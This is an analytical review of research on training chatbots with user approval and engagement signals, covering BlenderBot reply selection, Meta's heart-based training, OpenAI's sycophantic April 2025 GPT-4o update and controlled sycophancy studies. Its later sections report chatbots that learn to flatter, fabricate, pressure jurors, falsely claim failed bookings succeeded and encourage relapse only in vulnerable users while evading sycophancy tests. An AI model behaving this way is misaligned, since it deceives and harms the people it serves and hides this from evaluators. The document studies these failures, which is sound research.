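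Suppose the chatbot remarks that teachers have an easy life, and a user answers, "That's a ridiculous thing to say about teachers. My sister works sixty hours a week and buys her own pens." The answer has 20 words, so the remark counts as a success under all three definitions that ignore tone, but it would presumably fail under the other three.

For each definition, the team trained a reward model to predict success from the conversation so far and a candidate reply. They then used it for best-of-N selection, with N = 20, on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot. The baseline was the same chatbot without a reward model. The team also tested selecting the most probable of the 20 candidates under the chatbot's own policy.

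GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, judged whether each reply was controversial, unfriendly or seeking information. Crowdworkers compared the new replies with the baseline's. The new replies' "lead" below is the percentage of comparisons they won minus the percentage the baseline won.

| What the chatbot's replies were selected for | Lead with crowdworkers | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeking information |
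| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (baseline) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Highest probability | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User writes 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| User writes 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| 5 words or more, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 words or more, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
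| 5 words or more, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Selecting for any reply produced the most controversial chatbot, while selecting for joy produced the least controversial one, with half the baseline's rate of controversial replies. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot selected for any reply was "possibly" provoking users into responding one more time, but they did not test this explanation. No live users talked to these versions, so we don't know whether the controversial replies would have drawn more answers than the bland ones.

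The crowdworkers' instructions defined a good reply as sensible, engaging and friendly, which should have helped the joy version. Yet the version selected for answers of 20 words or more had the largest lead, although it was less friendly than the baseline. A developer who checked only which replies people preferred could have chosen it without noticing that it was less friendly. We can conclude much less from the "user replies" version's score of −1, because the team stopped at 100 comparisons, which leaves a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

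### Could the difference be chance?

The percentages for controversial and unfriendly replies come from 200 replies per version. The "user replies" version therefore gave 49 controversial replies, against 34 for the baseline. With 0.2075 as the combined rate, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.2075 \times 0.7925}{200}} \approx 0.041$$

The difference of 0.075 is 1.85 standard errors. If the two versions were equally controversial, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The "highest probability" version is arguably a fairer comparison, because it also picks from 20 candidates. That gap is 0.085, which would occur by chance about 3% of the time. However, Pang and colleagues compared seven versions with the baseline on six measures, and about two of those 42 comparisons should pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

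The evidence that the signals differ from each other is much stronger. The gap between selecting for any reply and selecting for joy is 16 points, or 4.3 standard errors, so the choice of signal almost certainly changed how controversial the chatbot was. Part of that gap exists because selecting for joy made the chatbot milder than the baseline, a difference that chance would produce only about 1% of the time. The evidence on unfriendliness is weaker. The "user replies" version gave 25 unfriendly replies and the baseline gave 18, a difference that chance would produce about a quarter of the time.

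The labels add some uncertainty. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a reply contained anything controversial, without defining the word, and its answers matched their own more than 90% of the time on 50 examples. Random errors would tend to hide a difference between versions rather than create one. More importantly, a controversial reply isn't necessarily a provocation. A sincere opinion about social injustice might count as controversial, and Pang and colleagues caution that a chatbot with fewer controversial replies may be avoiding serious subjects. The "unfriendly" label was also broad, since its instructions included a merely flippant reply as an example.

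Pang and colleagues conclude that signals based on conversation length tend to increase both kinds of reply. For controversial replies, the table supports this only for the "user replies" signal. Selecting for answers of 20 words or more left the rate of controversial replies unchanged, and selecting for 5 words or more raised it by only four in 200.

None of these versions learned from the length of the whole conversation. The team tried labelling replies by how many more messages or words the user wrote, but the resulting reward models were right less than 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so the team dropped them. One of the abandoned labels required at least two more messages from the user, the rule that worked best for Chai. The BlenderBot result therefore doesn't show whether Chai's chatbots became more provocative.

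Another failed attempt, to predict whether a reply would make the user angry or disgusted, counts somewhat against the provocation explanation. The predictions were only about 55% accurate. If a reward model could barely recognise such replies, it would have had trouble learning to select them because they provoke anger.

### Persistent trolls

The same result can have a less sinister cause. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed the first three and a half months of the BlenderBot data and found that about 30% of participants held adversarial conversations, in which they tested the chatbot's limits or sent it toxic messages. These conversations averaged 25.2 messages, compared with 22.1 for the others. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.6% in the others.

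Inappropriate replies were thus four times as common in the adversarial conversations, which ran longer. A reward model could learn to associate such replies with the user sending another message, even if the user would have continued anyway. The difference in length is small, since the chatbot's final message made up roughly one in 13 of its messages in adversarial conversations and one in 12 in the others. But picking the highest-scoring of 20 candidate replies can turn a slight preference into a noticeable change in behaviour.

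Retraining the "user replies" version without the adversarial conversations would test whether persistent trolls caused its controversial replies. If the retrained version still produced such replies, trolls would be a less likely cause.

### What draws an answer elsewhere

*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained models on 133 million pairs of examples, mostly Reddit comments that had received different amounts of feedback. Comments containing a question mark, "why" or "how" tended to start longer threads, while those containing "lol", "nice" or "awesome" tended to start shorter ones. Thread length had a correlation of only 0.33 with a comment's net upvotes, so the comments people answer are fairly different from the ones they approve of.

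The study could easily have missed provocation, though. When Gao and colleagues built the training pairs, they never used a comment with more downvotes than upvotes as the better example, however many replies it drew. This rule would have excluded many of the comments that draw replies because people hate them.

Selecting for any reply also raised the share of BlenderBot's responses that sought information by 15 points, twice the rise in controversial responses. But selecting the most probable candidate raised that share by 10.5 points, so much of the increase may come from choosing among 20 candidates, whatever the criterion.

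When a user is already hostile, a continuation signal can penalise good behaviour. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes chatbots that talked with people who had posted toxic comments. About 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility. The chatbots typically stayed calm, which sometimes helped redirect the conversation, but in many other cases the person gave up and left. A "user replies" label would mark the last calm reply before the person left as a failure and favour replies that prolong the quarrel, such as Chirpy Cardinal's requests for an explanation. De Freitas and colleagues likewise linked anger at a manipulative farewell to extra messages.

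Affection may prolong conversations more than hostility does. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a message expressing the user's or the chatbot's romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. When the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was over 50% longer. These are correlations from an unusual group of users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. Still, a model trained to prolong such conversations could plausibly learn to express romantic interest before it learned to provoke users.

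### Training for an audience's approval

More recent experiments have trained language models to win over a simulated audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two openly available models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models wrote competing versions of each message, and 20 personas played by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the models on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict the personas' reasons.

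Training raised the share of campaign statements with charged populist language from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23.0% to between 24% and 25% for Llama. The increase was modest, but it appeared with both models and both training methods, and again when El and Zou replaced the personas with simple demographic profiles. In one case, the original statement called the candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained models wrote about the "radical progressive left's assault" on it.

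The study's more dramatic figures are less convincing. The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation reported in its abstract is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Llama's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same method. The study counted any number or quantity that was not in the source article as disinformation. The reported 16.3% increase in encouraging harmful behaviour is about three more posts in 1,024, and this measure fell slightly on average with the demographic audience.

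In these experiments, unlike in conversation, the audience reads two finished messages and picks one, so a message can't gain anything by irritating a reader into answering. The populist lines also attack people outside the intended audience, whereas a chatbot that insults its user insults the person who decides its reward. Training on approval might therefore teach a chatbot to attack the user's opponents, which would be closer to flattering the user than to provoking them.

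It is also unclear how well the simulated voters, whose personas included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, represent real ones. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 choices, but El and Zou did not test the campaign statements on real people.

Humour may be an exception to the idea that approval discourages offence. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) had six language models write five punchlines for each of 10,000 set-ups, then used a model trained on Reddit users' reactions to jokes to pick the funniest. More toxic jokes generally got higher humour scores, by up to 20% for some models. The set-ups came from jokes whose original punchlines relied on stereotypes, so they were more likely to lead to offensive responses than ordinary small talk would be.

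In an experiment closer to conversation, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen3 models to play a prosecutor with three turns to convince a simulated juror. They rewarded the models mainly for how far the juror moved towards conviction. With a stubborn juror, the models went from inventing about one claim per case to more than six. They also put more pressure on the juror, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". The researchers also classed threats as a bad tactic, but fabrication, distortion and pressure grew most.

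A penalty for bad tactics reduced the models' use of pressure more than their use of fabrication and distortion. The juror answered every message, so the models did not have to provoke a response. The experiment shows that rewarding an effect on the listener can teach harmful tactics, but which tactics a model learns depends on the effect the developer rewards.

### Which signals the charge fits

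It is reasonable to suspect that one signal, whether the user replies, rewards provocation. The BlenderBot result suggests this, but it is close to the threshold for statistical significance, and persistent trolls might explain it. The evidence on positive sentiment and joy suggests that those signals discourage provocation. The results for a required answer length fall in between, with no clear effect on controversy and a possible effect on friendliness.

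No experiment has shown that training on end-of-conversation ratings leads a chatbot to provoke its users. MILABOT's users gave lower ratings after openings about news or politics, so training on those ratings would, if anything, discourage controversy.

A better test of the "user replies" signal would take little effort. Detecting a rise from 17.0% to 24.5% with 80% power takes about 455 replies per version, and Meta has released the BlenderBot conversations. Finding out whether controversial replies draw more answers would take a live trial. Nobody seems to have published one, or to have repeated the experiment with a current language model.

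## Whether approval buttons reward flattery

A heart or a thumbs-up records approval of one reply, and an annoyed user has little reason to press either. Approval buttons are therefore unlikely to reward provocation, but they could easily reward flattery. Meta reported that training a widely used chatbot on hearts made it more cheerful and more likely to say goodbye. OpenAI reported that a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was one of several changes that led to a version of ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

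### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues could choose from the heart, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on Meta's assistant. They checked how well each one predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. A share of hearted replies ten percentage points higher on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The team chose hearts partly for this reason.

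The link with retention is a weak argument for training on hearts. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so a difference of ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate. The team's training later raised that rate by at most 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, and the relation held for such small changes, that gain would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

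The team trained the reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart. Its input was each reply and up to ten turns of the conversation. Given one reply with a heart and one without, both from later conversations, it scored the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores also had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the heart rate over ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But the model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

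The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot from Meta's Llama 3 70B. Each version learned from three reward models, with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts, depending on the version. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
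| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Violations in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lighter weight and 28% with the heavier one. The heavier weight added 280 hearts per million prompts, but 998,720 replies still got none. The margins of error run from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million for the lighter weight and from 187 to 374 for the heavier one. The real margins are probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The gain from the heavier weight is almost certainly real, but the gain from the lighter one is less certain.

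Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret, because a score of this kind has no natural zero: adding 10 to every score would change the percentages without changing which replies the model prefers. The differences mean more. The team trained the helpfulness model so that the gap between two scores predicts how often annotators would prefer one reply to the other:

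$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The score fell by 0.25 at the heavier weight. If the scores are well calibrated, annotators comparing two replies with this gap would prefer the more helpful one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for equal replies. At the lighter weight, the gap is 0.07 and the figure is 52%. The chatbot did become less helpful, but by less than "16%" might suggest.

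### Cheerful goodbyes

The most visible change after training on hearts was in tone. The chatbot wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, though its replies hardly changed in length. When a user thanked it, the original version answered "No worries, take care!", while a version trained on hearts wished the user a blessed day filled with joy, love and positivity. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

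Wishing someone a blessed day is warm, but it isn't flattery, because it misleads nobody. Han and colleagues did not test whether the new versions agreed with users' mistakes more often or praised bad work, so we don't know whether training on hearts taught the chatbot these more serious forms of sycophancy. The heart model offered little protection against them, though, because its scores didn't distinguish true answers from false ones and so couldn't favor an honest correction over a pleasant falsehood. Only the helpfulness and safety rewards could discourage such falsehoods.

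The chatbot also became more likely to close conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", about half as often as the original. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart, because people tend to give hearts as a conversation ends. One trained version answered a user's greeting with "It was nice chatting with you" and wished them a wonderful day. The version with the heavier weight answered a string of gibberish with one farewell after another.

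The goodbyes accounted for few of the extra hearts. At the heavier weight, the chatbot wrote "bye" in about 20,800 more replies per million. If each of those replies was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they would add about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Other closing phrases may have added some more, but most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. A developer could therefore remove the goodbyes and lose few hearts. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is also high.

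Meta's result is the clearest evidence that training on users' signals doesn't always prolong conversation. When Pang and colleagues selected BlenderBot's replies for getting any answer at all, the chatbot sought information more often. Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot seek information less often. But Han and colleagues did not report how long conversations lasted, so people may have kept talking even though the chatbot asked them less.

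Meta was more cautious with its AI characters. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They kept only the thumbs-up model and used it, like their predictions of continued conversation, only to help choose training examples.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI wrote in its review that, as well as flattering people, the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

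OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies, and that this probably amplified the shift.

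An added reward can have this effect even if the main one stays exactly as it was. Suppose ChatGPT is choosing between two replies to Ana about her gloomy green kitchen, and its total reward is a weighted average of the two signals (the numbers are invented):

| Reply | Main reward | Predicted thumbs-up | Total with 20% on thumbs | Total with 40% on thumbs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The green is probably too dark for a north-facing room | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
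| She has a wonderful eye for colour | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The main reward is always higher for the honest reply. When thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply still scores higher overall, but at 40% the compliment does. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used, so nobody outside the company can tell how far the balance between the two rewards shifted.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users seemed to like the new model. The A/B tests were unlikely to expose flattery, because one of their measures was the same kind of thumbs data that had served as a reward in training. The release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had only these impressions as grounds for holding back the update,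 and it released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

### Which change was to blame

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred replies from the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. If so, return visits did not correct the error in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, at least over the length of that test. This matters for developers who hope that retention will expose flattery.

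OpenAI wrote in its review that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the investigation's reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts may be accurate if the concern never became a formal objection, but it is harder to call sycophancy a blind spot if staff had already recognized the problem.

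The two accounts also differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found a single cause, which was that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. In its review, OpenAI attributes the problem to a combination of changes, including the use of thumbs data. The company's account deserves more weight on a technical question like this, although a company also has reasons to avoid naming one avoidable mistake. Neither account compares the full update with the same update without the thumbs reward, a test that would settle the matter.

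GG, the version that OpenAI restored, is evidence that the sycophancy had more than one cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI added the extra thumbs reward only in HH, so that reward can't explain GG's behaviour. But thumbs data may have influenced GG in another way. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode, says that the company teaches its models partly by incorporating thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and does not describe this as new.

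A written rule against flattery had not prevented the problem. Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI's published model guidelines already said the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

### What OpenAI did next

In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. The review a few days later contained more specific promises:

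- to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good
- to add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- to give testers' impressions more weight in the final decision
- to let volunteers try some models before release
- to announce updates along with their known limitations

OpenAI called thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and it did not promise to stop training on them. Training on thumbs-down alone could still teach a chatbot to avoid disagreement, because users can press it when a reply corrects them. It could, however, help catch broken code and misunderstood questions without rewarding compliments.

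GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

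In late 2025, Altman told staff in another memo to make "better use of user signals", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Tangermann in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. The memo also said that OpenAI should top rankings based on users' votes, such as LM Arena. Tangermann concludes that the company was pursuing engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. That is possible, but the quote doesn't show which signals OpenAI meant or how it would use them. A team could use the same signals to find where a chatbot fails.

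### Whether people rate sycophantic replies higher

Neither company published an experiment that isolates flattery, but researchers have run such experiments by giving people replies that differ mainly in how much they affirm the user. Before these experiments, Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that preference data of the kind used to train chatbots could favour replies that agreed with the user, even when those replies were no more truthful.

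*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that sided with either the writer or the Reddit readers. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher participants rated the sycophantic version on seven-point scales.

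| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Likelihood of using it again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, with friendly or machine-like style | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to an AI or a person | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

All six differences are statistically significant and amount to quality ratings about 9% to 15% higher. A friendly style had no significant effect on perceived quality, so a warm tone alone doesn't explain the result. Participants also rated the same words 0.64 points higher when they believed a person had written them, so flattery and the advice itself were not the only things that affected the scores.

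The main weakness is that all three experiments compare approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral condition. Their 2025 preprint of the same title gives the instructions for the live chat, in which one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second chatbot had to condemn people whatever they had done, so participants may have marked it down for being unfair rather than for being honest. The imagined conflicts partly avoid this problem because the critical reply agreed with the forum's verdict.

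### Compared with a neutral chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included the missing condition, a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Its instructions on tone and style matched those of the sycophantic chatbot. In an experiment with 391 people who wanted advice on a personal situation, the sycophantic chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one on emotional support and 0.73 higher on making people feel validated. The two did not differ significantly on practical advice or new perspectives.

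Another 500 people talked briefly to three unlabeled chatbots in random order, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. People therefore seem to prefer affirmation for how it feels, and a single score for the whole conversation can't separate that feeling from the quality of the advice.

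The preference also lasted throughout a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did. They also felt more understood from the start, and that feeling grew faster than in the neutral group. This matters for OpenAI's promise to rely on long-term satisfaction, because people did not tire of affirmation after three weeks. The result might differ in a longer trial or with a chatbot as effusive as the April 2025 version of ChatGPT.

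Ibrahim and colleagues define sycophancy as active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning. Some participants were presumably right about their situation, so affirming them was correct. The results show that people like affirmation, even when it is unwarranted, but not that they like it more when it is unwarranted.

### When more flattery earned nothing

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a limit to the effect. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. A second had no special instructions, a third was mildly sycophantic, and a fourth was instructed to agree with and validate the user even at the expense of the facts. Two hundred people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions and rated it on five-point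 scales.

The objective version came last, with an average satisfaction score of 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the default version. It also scored lower for respect and trust. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default. After adjustment, the strongly sycophantic version scored about 0.12 points lower than the default for satisfaction. With roughly 50 people per version, a small advantage could have gone undetected, but a large one is unlikely.

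Flattery did not prolong the conversations either. People averaged 3.57 exchanges per topic with the objective version and 3.28 with the strongly sycophantic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants were paid and limited to seven exchanges per topic, so this is weak evidence about how people behave outside a study.

The objective version may have scored lower because of its manner rather than its honesty. Naveed and Fain did not vary warmth separately from agreement, so a chatbot that disagreed more warmly might have scored as well as the default. Cheng and colleagues found that style had little effect on perceived quality, but they tested it only in a single written reply about an imagined conflict. Nobody yet knows how much of the 0.65-point gap a developer could close by changing the chatbot's manner.

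Affirmation may raise ratings until people notice it, which would explain all these results. Cheng and colleagues' participants called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair about as often as other participants called the critical one, so most of them probably didn't realise it was flattering them. ChatGPT's users did notice in April 2025, when it told one of them that a café selling soggy cereal "has potential". In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users report that ChatGPT's feedback became meaningless once they saw it would validate any position, though others welcomed the support. If this explanation is right, training on approval would favour flattery that is hard to recognise.

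None of these experiments used heart or thumb buttons. Every participant had to answer the questions, whereas about one reply in a thousand on Meta's chatbot gets a heart. The people who press these buttons may be more affectionate than the average user, which would strengthen the bias towards warm replies, but no one has measured this.

### Testing a chatbot for sycophancy

A developer who trains on approval needs a measure of sycophancy that doesn't depend on users' opinions. Some existing tests state a view in the prompt and check whether the model adopts it. *SycophancyEval*, which Sharma and colleagues introduced, includes requests for feedback on the same piece of work with and without a stated opinion, such as that the user really likes it. *ELEPHANT* tests personal advice, in part by describing one conflict from each side and checking whether the model tells both people they are not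 at fault. In a version of *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a simulated user repeatedly challenges the model's answer.

Naveed and Fain ran these tests on the same versions that their participants rated:

| Test | Objective | Default | Strongly sycophantic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with the user's view on questions about language research | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
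| Accepts the user's assumptions when giving advice | 20.3% | 50.5% | 71.6% |
| Tells both sides of a conflict that they are not at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 62.7% |
| Gives warmer feedback if the user likes the work | 65.2% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Has the right answer after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |

In the first row, 50% is neutral because each question has two possible answers. The feedback row leaves out ties, so 50% is neutral there too.

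All the versions scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test without user pressure, so the instructions changed whether the model kept to its answers under pressure but not its underlying knowledge. The default version was moderately sycophantic on most tests, but it judged work that the user liked as badly as the strongly sycophantic version did. A developer who ran only one of these tests could easily miss a problem.

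Comparing this table with the participants' ratings shows why satisfaction is a poor basis for choosing a version. A developer who relied on the ratings would have rejected the objective version and had no clear reason to prefer the default to the strongly sycophantic version, which abandoned or lacked the right answer in more than nine cases out of ten.

High scores on sycophancy tests don't show that approval buttons caused the sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from seven companies and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models took the writer's side in 51% of the conflicts where Reddit readers had blamed the writer. All 11 date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers trained them in different ways. Paid raters can also favour agreeable answers, so a model may be sycophantic before it is trained on any approval-button ratings.

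To find out what the buttons add, a developer would need to run the same tests on versions of a model that differ only in the weight given to approval, like the three that Meta trained. *ELEPHANT*'s two-sided conflicts would suit this well, because the score doesn't depend on knowing who was right. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% with 80% power takes about 1,250 conflicts per version, and Naveed and Fain used 1,591. Meta could have run such a test without exposing any users to the new versions.

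## When high ratings come from users who are harmed

Satisfaction scores like those in the flattery experiments are averages, and an average can rise while a few users come to harm. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are gamblers trying to stop. The old version urges them to let someone else look after their bank cards, which annoys them, and they give it two stars. The new version tells them that their luck is about to turn, and they give it five. If nobody else's rating changes, the average rises by

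$$0.02 \times (5 - 2) = 0.06 \text{ stars}$$

If ratings varied as much as they did in the 2017 Alexa Prize, an A/B test would need about 9,800 ratings per version to detect this reliably, more than most tests collect. A company with millions of users could collect that many, but it would record the change as a small improvement. Breaking the ratings down by type of user wouldn't help either, because the gamblers would appear to be the users most pleased with the new version.

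### Why training can find a small group

The A/B test averages over everyone, which dilutes the gamblers' three-star gain fiftyfold. Training need not dilute it, because the policy chooses each reply in light of what this particular user has written. Let $p$ be the share of users who can be swayed, $r_s$ their average rating and $r_o$ the average of everyone else. Training tries to raise

$$p\,r_s + (1-p)\,r_o$$

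If the chatbot can recognise the gamblers, it can raise $r_s$ without changing $r_o$, which raises the total however small $p$ is. If it can't, it has to encourage everyone or no one, and the other users may rate it lower for bad advice. With the numbers above, encouraging everyone raises the total only if the others' average falls by less than 0.06/0.98, or about 0.061 stars. The other users' disapproval therefore protects the gamblers, but only while the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart.

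Approval buttons could make the problem worse, because few people press them. If the 2% of users who can be swayed press thumbs-up ten times as often as everyone else, they will supply about 17% of the thumbs-up ratings in the training data.

### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues tested how training on ratings from such users affects a chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. They counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on both groups and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

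| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk, about urges such as drinking, gambling or theft | Support for the urge | To encourage it and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event with a tool that always fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
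| Advice on whether to try something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after taking the risk | To play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, although the original model almost never gave them outside the risky-advice setting. It was, however, already fairly sycophantic about politics. In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained chatbot called this "a temporary loan" and added a tip for not getting caught. The researchers saw the same kinds of behaviour when they trained Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

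In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad replies. This is believable for bookings, since no user can see that the tool has failed, but much less so for therapy conversations, where many people would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement to relapse.

### Singling out two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. The susceptible users, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The rest, described as independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

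A profile that calls someone gullible is an unusually clear cue. In follow-up tests, with half of the users susceptible, the researchers made it harder to recognise them:

- When the only difference between the profiles was a liking for red or for blue, the chatbot learned to target the susceptible users even faster. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful.
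- When there were no profiles and the users' messages differed only subtly, the chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart in conversations of one turn, but had no trouble with two.
- When both groups opened with identical messages, the chatbot could learn who was susceptible only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

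The last result is consistent with the arithmetic above. A chatbot that is unsure whom it is talking to risks a bad rating from independent users, and the risk grows as susceptible users become rarer. For this reason, Williams and colleagues expect the 75% and 20% figures to change with the mix of users. The 2% result therefore applies to a chatbot that has good cues about which kind of user it is talking to, though a product that remembers past conversations may well have them.

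### What the standard tests missed

The researchers tested the trained chatbots with two of the sycophancy tests in *SycophancyEval* and a test for toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users. When 2% of the users were susceptible, the scores no longer differed from the original model's.

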